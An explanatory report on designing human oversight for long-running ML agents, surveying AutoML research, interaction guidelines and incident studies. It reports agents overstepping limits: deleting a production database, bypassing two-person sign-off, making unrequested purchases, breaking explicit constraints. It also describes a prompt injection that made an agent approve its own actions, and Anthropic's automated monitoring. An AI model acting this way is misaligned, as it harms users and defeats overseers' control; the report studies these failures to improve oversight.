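# Human oversight and interaction design for autonomous learning systems in open-ended settings

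## What is different about machine learning that runs itself?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It produces a model, a mathematical function that takes a query (such as a photograph, or a shop and a date) and returns a response (the name of the animal in the photograph, or the number of loaves the shop will sell). A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its responses fit a set of known examples. In the simplest case, the model is a straight line, y = ax + b, and training finds the a and b that bring the line closest to the data. Computers have done this fitting on their own since the 1950s, but people still did nearly everything else, including deciding what to predict, finding the data and noticing when the predictions had gone bad.

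Autonomous learning systems do most or all of that surrounding work without a person directing each step. Many of them are now agents, which in 2026 usually means language models that use tools such as a command line to plan and take many actions towards a goal. A run, which is the work from the instruction to the result, can last for hours or days. Human oversight means monitoring the system and being able to correct, overrule or stop it. Interaction design covers what the system shows people, when it prompts them for a response and what they can change. Most established advice on interaction design is for tools that do a short, well-defined task while the user watches.

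### The five phases of the work

*The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2022) divides machine learning work into five phases. A hypothetical retailer, for example, might want to know how much of each product its shops will sell next week.

Somebody first has to formulate the problem by turning "better forecasts" into a task with a measurable objective. They must decide which products to forecast, how many days ahead, and whether an unsold crate counts as heavily as an empty shelf. Mistakes at this step are serious. Khuat and colleagues give the example of a model that allocates a health budget to minimise infections. It could "solve" an epidemic by withdrawing care from the infected, who would then die sooner.

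The next phase, data preparation, involves filling gaps, removing faulty records, and constructing the features, or input variables, that the model will use. A shopkeeper knows that Saturdays differ from Tuesdays, but a program can't be relied on to work out the day of the week from a raw date. Building the model, the third phase, means choosing a type of model and its hyperparameters (settings that stay fixed during training, such as the number of layers in a neural network) and comparing the candidates on data that training did not use. In deployment, engineers connect the chosen model to the live ordering system, check that live data resemble the training data, and keep the old version in case they need it. The fifth phase, monitoring and updating, has no end. As shoppers' habits change, the forecasts stop matching sales, and someone has to notice and decide whether a new model is worth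 building.

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes choices in this process that a data scientist would otherwise make. Developers first applied it to the third phase. A typical AutoML program picks a model type and hyperparameters, trains the model, scores it, and uses the score to choose a more promising combination, repeating these steps until the time or computing budget runs out. By 2022 developers had extended AutoML back to parts of data preparation and, most recently, forward to deployment. They had done little to automate problem formulation and had only begun to automate monitoring.

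Even on the tasks the software was built for, people had to narrow the search, choose the measure of success and discard useless features by hand. In 2020 the AutoML vendor DataRobot introduced a scheme in which retrained "challenger" models run alongside the "champion" in use. The software could easily have replaced the champion itself, but DataRobot left the final decision to a designated approver. Khuat and colleagues presume this was for reasons of governance.

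Automated learning also becomes autonomous in the fifth phase, by the definition that Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2020) had already proposed in *AutonoML*. An autonomous program keeps adjusting its model as circumstances change, whereas an automated one stops once it has found an excellent model. Ideally, people only set up the autonomous program's task and supply expert knowledge. Approval therefore becomes outdated, since the model a reviewer passed in March may not be the one running in April. A system that also modifies how it learns makes this problem worse.

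### Closed worlds and open worlds

Khuat and colleagues distinguish two things that full automation could mean. The first is automation in a closed world, where people fix the problem in advance, including its data, constraints and measure of success, and the system searches for the best solution within those bounds. Such a system can still outperform people. In the board game Go, the model case, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with the rules, a way of telling who had won, and random moves, and within days of playing against itself it could beat top human players. A closed-world system can also cope with ordinary drift, such as a slow rise in sales of oat milk, because the problem itself stays the same.

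In an open world, no data set covers everything that can happen, the kinds of facts that matter can change, and the system has to work out what situation it is in. The three authors therefore split the first phase into formulating the problem and understanding the context. Even in their most advanced scenario, people still formulate the problem, in the sense of wanting something, while the machine takes over understanding the context. A user might enter only "prediction", "bushfire" and "USA", and the system would look for suitable data and perhaps start from a model built for Australia. An investor might hand over a portfolio with the instruction to "maximise money in one year" and leave the system to choose its own sub-goals.

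Khuat and colleagues summarise in which phases the work still needs people:

| Phase | AutoML in 2022 | Closed world, fully automated | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem and understanding its context | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Preparing data | Yes | No | No |
| Building the model | Yes | No | No |
| Deploying it | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring and updating it | Yes | No | No |

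"No" here means that the system can manage without people; the paper insists that automation should remove the need for human involvement but keep the option. The two future scenarios differ in only one cell, but that difference changes what a reviewer has to check. If people wrote the whole specification, the reviewer can compare the result with it. If the system filled in part of the specification, the reviewer also has to judge whether the system understood the request, and may have no document to check that against.

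### From directing to loose management

Khuat and colleagues used these scenarios to forecast how people's jobs would change. In 2022 technicians still directed the software closely, which the paper likens to micro-management. Once a closed-world system could run the four technical phases, experts would focus on defining the problem well and would act as mentors and supervisors, checking the results and reviewing how the system reached them. With a proficient open-world system, they would be no more than "laissez-faire managers", whose interventions might even make the results worse. Khuat and colleagues still expected frequent real-time monitoring, emergency procedures for overriding the system, and new occupations, including "explainers", who would translate a system's behaviour for insurers or the police, and "sustainers", who would guard against harmful outcomes.

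The paper opens by asking whether human-computer interaction would then change in kind, and its answer is mixed. In the closed world, technicians who no longer tune models have more time to check them, a change in oversight that the paper calls "simply a matter of degree". For the open world, it predicts that the same trends will continue, along with a shift from instructing the system to collaborating with it.

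The argument that machine learning that runs itself differs only in degree assumes that people will use the time automation saves for oversight. They may, but nothing requires them to. More time also would not guarantee better checking, because operators know less about a system's state as it becomes more reliable, which is the central difficulty in the engineer Mica Endsley's model of oversight.

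### How far practice has come

The capability came from language models, a route that the 2022 review doubted. The review said that open-world learning would probably need explicit reasoning, meaning a layer of concepts, causal knowledge and logical inference on top of data-driven pattern recognition. This layer would be modelled on the slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2. The review did not commit to a single forecast, but it judged the reasoning of the language models of the day to be poor and said that people would soon recognise their output as mimicry.

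The systems that emerged were agents built on language models. The model takes an instruction in ordinary language and writes its next step, often as code. Conventional software executes the step and adds the output to the model's input, and the cycle repeats, hundreds of times if necessary. These agents did not need a separate symbolic module to understand context.

Capabilities also developed in a different order from the one Khuat and colleagues expected, which was complete technical automation first and an understanding of context later. A language model reads the brief, writes the data-cleaning code and proposes the next experiment by the same means, so models became competent in all five phases at once, though unevenly. As a result, there may be no moment when a person finishes specifying the task and hands it over.

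The most detailed figures on how much of this work agents now do come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and cover its own AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers track how much of their research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the results for August 2026 on a scale that the research group Epoch AI devised, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the process). Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Work that Claude led is at level AL4, where the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. No area that Anthropic measured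 had reached AL5.

In the 2022 forecast's terms, about a quarter of the work moved from directing to supervising in half a year. This is a rough measurement, which Anthropic drew from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

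METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks from mid-August to late October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. METR estimated AI's share at about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated their estimates as very weak evidence.

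METR describes a smaller role for AI than the 26% figure might suggest. It found that research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised the finding by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's account and the 26% figure are compatible if Claude leads many tasks and people keep the decisive ones. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

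The tasks that models can handle have also grown longer. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR result of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure. The Next Web also describes an internal Anthropic experiment that bears more directly on open-world work. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step requires interpreting context, which the 2022 paper predicted would come last.

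Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before execution and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, out of more than a billion that month. A second automated system later reviewed the records and flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. Together, these figures imply that the agents produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that a person read one in every million or two through this channel.

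Employees who set the agents to work presumably also read the results, so this is not all the human attention the work gets. It is still far from real-time human monitoring. Software does most of the monitoring and people see what it passes on, which looks more like a difference in kind.

### In the loop and on the loop

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe two roles a person can have in such an arrangement. With a human in the loop, the system prepares an action but does not carry it out until a person agrees. With a human on the loop, the system carries on while a person watches and may step in. If the person falls asleep, the work stops in the first case and continues in the second.

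DataRobot's approver was in the loop. An Anthropic employee who opens one of the 50 escalated transcripts is on the loop at best, because the actions in it have already happened. One run can combine both arrangements, waiting for a person before some actions and not before others. Writers on machine learning also use "human in the loop" for any learning that draws on human knowledge, but the narrower sense, in which the system waits for a person before acting, is the useful one for oversight.

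Suppose the invented retailer now starts using an agent. On the first of the month, the retailer's head of planning tells it to "improve our demand forecasts over the coming month." The agent is allowed to fetch data, retrain the forecasting model and deploy it, and the shops order stock based on the live model's forecasts. The planner has not said what "improve" means, so the agent reasonably takes it to mean reducing the gap between forecast and recorded sales.

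But sales records only show what customers bought, which may be less than they wanted. If a shop runs out of strawberries at noon, its records show low sales for that day. The retrained model then forecasts low sales, so the shop orders less and runs out earlier, and the next week's records seem to confirm the forecast. With the planner in the loop, the agent would pause before each deployment and show her the smaller forecast error. With the planner on the loop, it would deploy the model, and the smaller error would appear on her dashboard. In both cases, she would see the smaller error but not that the shelves had been empty.

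## Which interaction principles were made for bounded tools, and what do they assume?

Most of the advice available for designing the planner's dashboard comes from research on software that suggests a film, filters mail or fits a model, then leaves a person to decide what to do with the output. The best-known examples are lists of principles from 1999 and 2019 and a scale of automation from 2000. In 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University added a list for agents, which keeps a surprising amount of the older material.

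### The argument over agents in the 1990s

In the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction disagreed about how much a computer should do unasked. Some favoured direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects, such as by dragging a file into a folder, and sees the result at once. Ben Shneiderman was the best-known advocate of this approach. Others, notably Pattie Maes of MIT, wanted software agents that would watch the user and take over some of the work. An agent at the time might be a mail filter that had learned which messages its owner deletes.

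Shneiderman worried that users would not know what such an agent was about to do, or who was responsible when it did something foolish. The debate ended in a compromise, which Shneiderman describes as more automation for users "while preserving their sense of control and their responsibility" (quoted in Sun, Song and colleagues, *AutoML in The Wild*, 2023).

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft showed how the compromise could work in a product. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then weighed the likely benefits and drawbacks of acting, and either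 did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment for her to edit and save.

Horvitz listed twelve principles. Five concern whether and when to act. The automation should be worth having, allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, take account of the user's attention, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, and ask when an important doubt remains. Four deal with wrong guesses. The user should be able to start or stop the service directly and refine its results, a poor guess should do little harm, and the software should do less when it is less sure. The other three call for good manners, a memory of recent interactions, and continued learning from what the user does.

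LookOut shows what these principles meant in practice. If a message gave no clear day or time, LookOut opened the relevant week and left the rest to the user. If the user ignored its question, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz modelled LookOut on a courteous butler, and its user was always present.

### Levels of automation and a second axis

In 2000, the engineer Thomas Sheridan and the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens asked which parts of a job a machine should take over, and how far. They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation, from none to full, so a forecasting tool might do all of the analysis but place no orders. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's *Fits and Starts* (2021) summarises the criteria for choosing a level as the effect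 on people's own performance, the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its actions. Where the effects could be both large and harmful, a person has to be able to intervene.

For choosing and carrying out actions, the three used a scale of ten levels. At level one the computer gives no help. At level five it proposes an action and executes it if the person approves, and at level six it executes the action unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level seven the computer acts first and reports afterwards, if at all, and at level ten it ignores the person. The change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop therefore comes between levels five and six.

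On this scale, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman argued in 2020 that the two are instead separate axes, so a design can be high on both. An airbag is highly automated and gives the user no control, which is right for something that must work in milliseconds. A piano has no automation and gives the player a lot of control. A phone camera is high on both, because it sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer previews the picture, chooses when to take it and can delete the result.

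Shneiderman's argument shows that high automation and high control can coexist. This is a useful correction because it stops designers from treating each new automatic function as a reason to remove a control. But the camera is an easy case, since the photographer is present, the preview takes a second to check, and a bad photograph does no harm. The argument doesn't show that high automation and high control can coexist during a month of unattended retraining.

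### The 18 guidelines of 2019

By 2019, AI features had spread through consumer software, and designers had twenty years of scattered advice about them. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld, Horvitz and colleagues, 2019) condensed this advice into 18 guidelines, arranged by when they apply.

| Stage | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Initially | Make clear what it can do; make clear how well it can do it |
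| During interaction | Time its services to the context; show relevant information; match social norms; mitigate social biases |
| When wrong | Be easy to invoke, easy to dismiss and easy to correct; do less when in doubt; make clear why it did what it did |
| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from the user's behaviour; update and adapt cautiously; encourage detailed feedback; convey the consequences of user actions; provide global controls; notify users about changes |

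About half of these go back to Horvitz's list. The main additions concern honesty about performance, explanation, bias, and care when changing a product people already know.

According to Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, the team began with more than 150 recommendations from research papers, blog posts and internal documents. A student summary, Jude's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2020), puts the initial number at 168, which the team grouped into 35 concepts and then cut to 20 guidelines. The team then tested these in a modified heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators inspect a product against a checklist. Finally, 49 design practitioners tested the guidelines against 20 popular products, looking for places where each product followed or broke them.

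The validation tested whether designers could understand the guidelines and find them relevant to real products, not whether people make better decisions with a product that follows them. The choice of products also matters, because Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* that both the 1999 and the 2019 lists were mainly for bounded, discrete tasks such as recommendations and search.

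### What users of AutoML reported

People who used AutoML around 2020 are the closest historical parallel to the planner. Like the planner, they handed part of the model-building to software and had to decide whether to believe the result. Studies of these users are small and the tools are old, so the studies are evidence about how people respond to delegation, not about what current systems can do.

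Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, in *Trust in AutoML* (2020), ran an experiment with 20 students who had some machine learning experience. Each student looked at screenshots from a commercial AutoML tool that had built models for approving loans, and at a version that added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool constructed new features. Average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale with the added material. Three of the 20 would have deployed a model based on the basic screens, compared with 16 after seeing the additions.

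That large effect is slightly worrying because the experiment never measured whether the models deserved the extra trust. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland cite an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people who interacted with a model instead became less confident in its performance, even when their guidance had made it more accurate. Trust ratings are evidently a poor substitute for checking whether people rely on the right models.

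People who used AutoML professionally were harder to satisfy. Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 of them for *Whither AutoML?* (2021). They rated their tools an average of 4.4 out of 5 for ease of use but only 2.8 for transparency, the lowest score of any quality. Charts did not reassure them when they had to justify a model to someone else. Six said they went back to building models by hand for critical projects because they wanted more control, and several built a second model manually to check the automatic one.

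Sun and colleagues heard similar things from 19 AutoML users in 2022. Two described AutoML as a "double black-box" because one opaque process was producing another. An engineer in finance compared the new model's credit scores with those of an older model the company already trusted, and treated a large difference as a warning. This is a sensible check, but it needs a trusted older model and will also flag a new model that differs because it is better.

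Users also disagreed about how much control they wanted. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 data workers and managers, of whom eight were using AutoML, ten were experimenting with it and the rest only knew about it. Experts wanted to customise everything. People with less training preferred more automation, although they were the least able to spot a bad model, and one interviewee compared giving them the tools to handing a child a loaded gun. Pressure to work quickly also weakened oversight, because making good charts for people to inspect took time and companies cut that step where they could.

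It is unclear whether tools have since addressed these complaints. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) audited eight AutoML tools for use in hiring and found that most still gave users little control over fairness settings and no real way to override a decision.

### Five things the older principles take for granted

The older lists of principles depend on at least five conditions that nobody needed to write down when the user performed every consequential action herself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about one of them, the user's presence at every output.

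Horvitz's principles of considering the user's attention and asking her about important doubts assume that she is present, as do the 2019 guidelines on timing and easy dismissal. LookOut could withdraw without harm when the user didn't answer. An agent halfway through a month's work has no harmless default, because it must either stop work until she answers or continue without her answer.

The same lists assume that the user can check the output quickly. Horvitz wanted users to refine the software's results, and the 2019 guidelines call for easy correction. A user can check a draft appointment by reading one sentence of an email and looking at a date. Correcting a forecast is only easy once somebody knows it is wrong, and the AutoML users who built a second model to find out had to do a lot of work first.

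The older principles assume a settled goal, even though Horvitz made uncertainty about goals a principle. In LookOut, the only uncertainty was in the software's estimate of what the user wanted. The user knew whether she wanted a meeting, the classifier had two categories to choose from, and a "yes" or "no" from her resolved the uncertainty. Asking about doubts and doing less when unsure (the latter is on both lists) work well in that situation. By contrast, the planner who typed "improve our demand forecasts" has not decided how to weigh unsold crates against empty shelves, and she may find out what she wants only after seeing the results.

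Another assumption is that mistakes are easy to undo. It underlies Horvitz's principle of minimising the cost of poor guesses and the 2019 guideline on easy dismissal. A wrong appointment took effect only if the user saved it. But when a shop has ordered too few strawberries, dismissing the forecast does not recover the day's lost sales. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did allow for this by treating the potential harm from an action as a reason to automate less.

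Of the five assumptions, the last, that the system stays the same between uses, is the one these lists support least clearly. Horvitz wanted software to keep learning, and the 2019 guidelines include adapting cautiously and notifying users about changes. But those guidelines are written for change slow enough for a notice to cover. The guidelines on making clear at the outset what a system can do, and how well, are useful only if that information still holds next week. The reliability criterion of 2000 has the same weakness, because designers measure reliability, choose a level of automation and then leave it in place. The planner's agent replaces the forecasting model every time it deploys, so earlier descriptions and measurements may no longer apply.

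### Fourteen principles for agents

To update the lists for agents, Zhu and colleagues searched a large computing library in April 2026 for papers on designing agents and human-agent interaction. They kept 106 published since 2019 and grouped the findings into 14 principles under the same four stages. The right-hand column below compares each principle with the 1999 and 2019 lists.

| Stage | Principle | Compared with the older lists |
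|---|---|---|
| Initially | Set accurate expectations | Restated |
| | Fit human likeness to the task | New |
| | Establish the relationship, such as assistant or companion | New |
| During interaction | Negotiate shared control | Extended: control shifts with the phase of the task and the risk |
| | Make intent transparent | Extended: from past actions to intentions |
| | Use appropriate social cues | Restated |
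| | Limit unprompted interventions | Restated |
| Over time | Adapt to the user's current state | Restated, with trust added |
| | Remember the user's goals and values | Extended: formerly recent interactions |
| | Prevent unhealthy dependency | New |
| | Behave consistently | Extended: formerly cautious adaptation |
| When things go wrong | Share the work of repair | Restated |
| | Fit recovery to the type of failure | Extended: formerly cheap wrong guesses |
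| | Explain the failure and acknowledge the mistake | Extended: formerly explanation alone |

Some of the extensions matter a good deal for long runs. Under shared control, the user should be able to override or adjust the agent's initiative at any point, and the balance of control may change as the work proceeds. The principle of consistency rests on work by Daronnat and colleagues, who found that people cope better with predictable errors than with random ones, even when accuracy is somewhat lower, because they can learn to compensate. This is awkward for a system that improves by changing itself, because each improvement may also change its errors.

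The three new principles cover human likeness, the kind of relationship and emotional dependency, which matter to someone talking to a machine but would help little with the planner's problem. None of the 14 principles requires that actions be reversible or that permissions expire, and none covers people who are affected by an agent they never use. The evidence partly explains these gaps, since the largest specialised groups of papers were on negotiation, education and health, and many dealt with older agents that followed scripts.

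Zhu and colleagues anticipate the objection about older agents and reply that the principles reflect the structure of the relationship between person and agent, whatever the underlying technology. That seems right for setting expectations, which people need from both scripts and language models. It is less convincing for delegation, because handing over a task and coming back the next day is a different relationship from holding a conversation.

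The team then used the principles to rate nine products on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). Three evaluators took part, spending about an hour and a half on each product. ChatGPT averaged +1.14, Anthropic's chat assistant Claude +0.64 and its programming agent Claude Code +0.43. Four products scored below zero: Ash, for mental health (−0.20), Pine AI, for personal finance (−0.25), Consensus, for searching academic papers (−0.31), and Character.ai, for companionship (−0.36). Products did best on the principles for the interaction itself and worst on those for use over time, where preventing dependency averaged −1.22 and remembering goals and values −0.50.

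These scores demonstrate the method more than they rank the products. The evaluators had helped write the principles, and only one of them gave each published rating. They could apply the principle on types of failure to only four of the nine products, because failures are hard to observe without staging them. An hour and a half of evaluation also provides little evidence about a run that lasts all night. Zhu and colleagues describe Claude Code as working with step-by-step user approval, which is the arrangement closest to a bounded tool.

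### Twelve ways the interaction fails

Wang and the same three colleagues later took the opposite approach and started from failures. They searched two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 cases in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. They classed an incident as low autonomy if the user was involved in each thing the agent contributed (453 cases) and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead (242). They use "agent" broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants.

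They kept the stages of the 2019 guidelines but merged the first, "initially", into "during interaction", because questions about what an agent is and what it can do stay open for as long as it works. Within the remaining stages they found 12 types of failure, and one incident can involve several. The last column gives the nearest 2019 guideline, though the matches are a matter of judgement and some are loose.

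| Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Nearest 2019 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | Make clear what the system can do |
| Unclear provenance of information | 184 | 40 | Make clear why the system did what it did |
| Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 | Show relevant information |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Provide global controls |
| Agent exceeds what the user delegated | 170 | 91 | Do less when in doubt |
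| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | Make clear how well the system works |
| No time to intervene | 6 | 54 | None |
| Attempt to stop or take over fails | 25 | 17 | Be easy to dismiss |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Be easy to correct |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 | Update and adapt cautiously |
| Delegated authority spreads to other uses | 16 | 28 | None |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | None |

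All 12 types occur at both levels of autonomy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its type. This would mean the older guidelines are still relevant, since most of the types have a counterpart there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is partly a product of their method. They derived the types from a collection made up mostly of low-autonomy incidents, and a collection made up mostly of incidents with autonomous agents might have produced different types.

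High-autonomy cases outnumber low-autonomy ones in only two rows, and neither row has a counterpart in the 2019 list. The counts can't show how common these failures are, because the databases record what journalists and others chose to report, and the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent. The incidents make it fairly clear why the old advice has a gap. A coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for a stop button to help. At Amazon, the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights when it was assigned to fix a bug. It bypassed the two-person sign-off that such changes normally needed and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

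Wang and colleagues attribute such failures less to the model than to the configuration, meaning how much the agent may do between points of human involvement. In their example, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs and discovered that it had bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had only been able to report, it would have returned a list. The retailer could likewise let its agent retrain the forecasting model but not deploy it. A bad forecast would remain a draft until the planner approved it, so the shops' orders would depend on how well she could check it.

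## At which points in a long run do people step in?

If each new forecast is kept as a draft, the planner has one chance to step in, just before deployment. A month-long run has at least six other points where she could do so. The table covers her agent's work from the instruction to the weeks after deployment, and its last column shows what it takes to catch the strawberry mistake (reading an empty shelf as low demand) at each point.

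| Intervention point | What she can still change | What she has to know | Cost of catching the mistake here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and limits | Everything, including the measure of success and the agent's permissions | What she wants and what must not happen | One more sentence in the instruction |
| Editing the plan | The steps, their order and who does them | Which steps a good forecast needs | A few minutes of rewriting |
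| Permitting an action | Whether this one action goes ahead | What the action will set off | The work behind the request |
| Interrupting mid-run | The steps still to come | What the agent is doing now and why it is wrong | Every step that relied on the mistake |
| Reviewing at a checkpoint | Everything after the last sound step | Which intermediate results are sound | Rerunning the later steps |
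| Accepting the result | Whether to use it | How the forecast treats days when shelves were empty | Most of the run |
| Watching after deployment | Future forecasts, but not past orders | What customers wanted and could not buy | Lost sales, and sales records distorted by the shortages |

### Five roles for the user

Not every agent lets people step in at all seven points. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role.

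An operator plans the work and does most of it, and the agent helps when asked. For example, a planner would build a forecast herself while the agent completed her code. A collaborator shares the plan with the agent, and can edit its output or take over a step at any time. A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which asks for her preferences and expert knowledge. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control once the run has started.

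The three authors define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They argue that developers can choose this level separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent might have to consult its user before every step, while a weak one might run unattended on a narrow task. To illustrate, they describe how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request, would behave at each of the five levels.

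The proposed test does not fit this claim well. In an "assisted evaluation", a tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The help it needed determines its level. The test therefore measures capability, since an agent that succeeds alone counts as level five even if its developer built it to consult the user constantly. The claim works better as advice to developers, because nobody has to remove the planner's sign-off just because an agent forecasts well.

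The essay also proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew the certificate whenever they changed the agent's tools, model or working environment.

### Setting the goal and editing the plan

Corrections take the least effort before the agent starts, but people often do not know what to specify. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In about 15% of these, the original instruction was ambiguous or incomplete, and the agent usually filled the gap with something plausible. For example, one developer asked for "pagination" and wanted separate pages, but the agent built an endlessly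 scrolling page. The planner's "improve" left a similar gap.

Agents sometimes break the limits they are given. The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Complaints became less frequent overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints made up a growing share of them. The planner would therefore do better to withhold the password for the ordering system than to ask the agent not to deploy.

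The user can correct the agent's interpretation of the task when it proposes a plan, before it spends hours on the work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype with a planning stage built for this purpose. The agent, which browses the web, writes code and handles files, asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists its intended steps in plain sentences. The user can rewrite the list, and work begins only when she accepts it.

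The team watched 12 people each use Magentic-UI for an hour, with three tasks running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and pricing annual passes to an aquarium. Participants often edited the plans, usually to add personal preferences. But the plans were short, with a median of two steps on three of the team's four benchmarks, and the agent could take many actions within one step. If the planner accepted the step "retrain the model on recent sales", she would not learn how the agent would treat an empty shelf.

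Cocoa, a document editor for researchers, lets people keep changing the plan after work has started. The agent proposes steps, and the user can edit them, assign some to herself, run them one at a time and correct each output before the next step uses it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) compared the editor with an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. Sixteen researchers used both to work on open questions from their own projects.

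Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat window, with median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness of the results did not differ significantly between the two. Participants edited about a third of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 17%. They spent 34% of the session passively reading output with Cocoa and 54% with chat.

People with more control used it and felt more in control, but the study did not show that their research improved. It also could not show which feature helped, because the chat window lacked both an editable plan and separate steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) separated planning from execution, but used an older model and everyday tasks such as planning a trip. According to Feng and colleagues' summary of that work, involving users during execution improved performance considerably but required a lot of mental effort.

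Seven of the 16 researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab, most participants had given the agent nearly every step, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, typically strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. One researcher often kept the last step because it contained the new idea, explaining, "I don't trust the agent". Seven people are too few to establish a trend, but the change is a reason to be careful with lab studies of delegation, where the results have no consequences for participants.

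### Permissions, interruptions and checkpoints

An approval prompt pauses the run before a particular action, so designers have to decide which actions need one. In Magentic-UI, the developers label each kind of action by whether it can be undone. Uploading a file always requires the user's permission, while scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether permission is needed. Study participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval. Four wanted to be able to change a proposed action, not only approve or reject it.

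Labels of this kind would not work well for the planner. After a new forecast is deployed, shops may place their orders before an engineer can restore the old model, even if restoring it takes only minutes. To show whether an action is reversible, the label would have to account for how other systems respond to it.

Requiring human approval also offers no protection if the agent can give that approval itself. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, and none worked with the normal safeguards on. When they switched the safeguards off, instructions planted in a web page could get the agent to log in to its own control panel and approve its own actions.

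A user who interrupts can change more than a single action, but only if she is watching and recognises that something is wrong. Interrupting is also more disruptive when the correction discards more of the finished work. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a paper on coding agents, recommends letting users replace or reject a single action while keeping the work they have already checked.

*CohortFlow* (2026) goes further for an agent that selects groups of patients for clinical research. It stores each correction as a change to the group's definition, which all later work then follows. The planner needs something similar. The agent may repeat a mistake at the next retraining if she corrects only one batch of strawberry data, but every later forecast should reflect a correction to the definition of demand.

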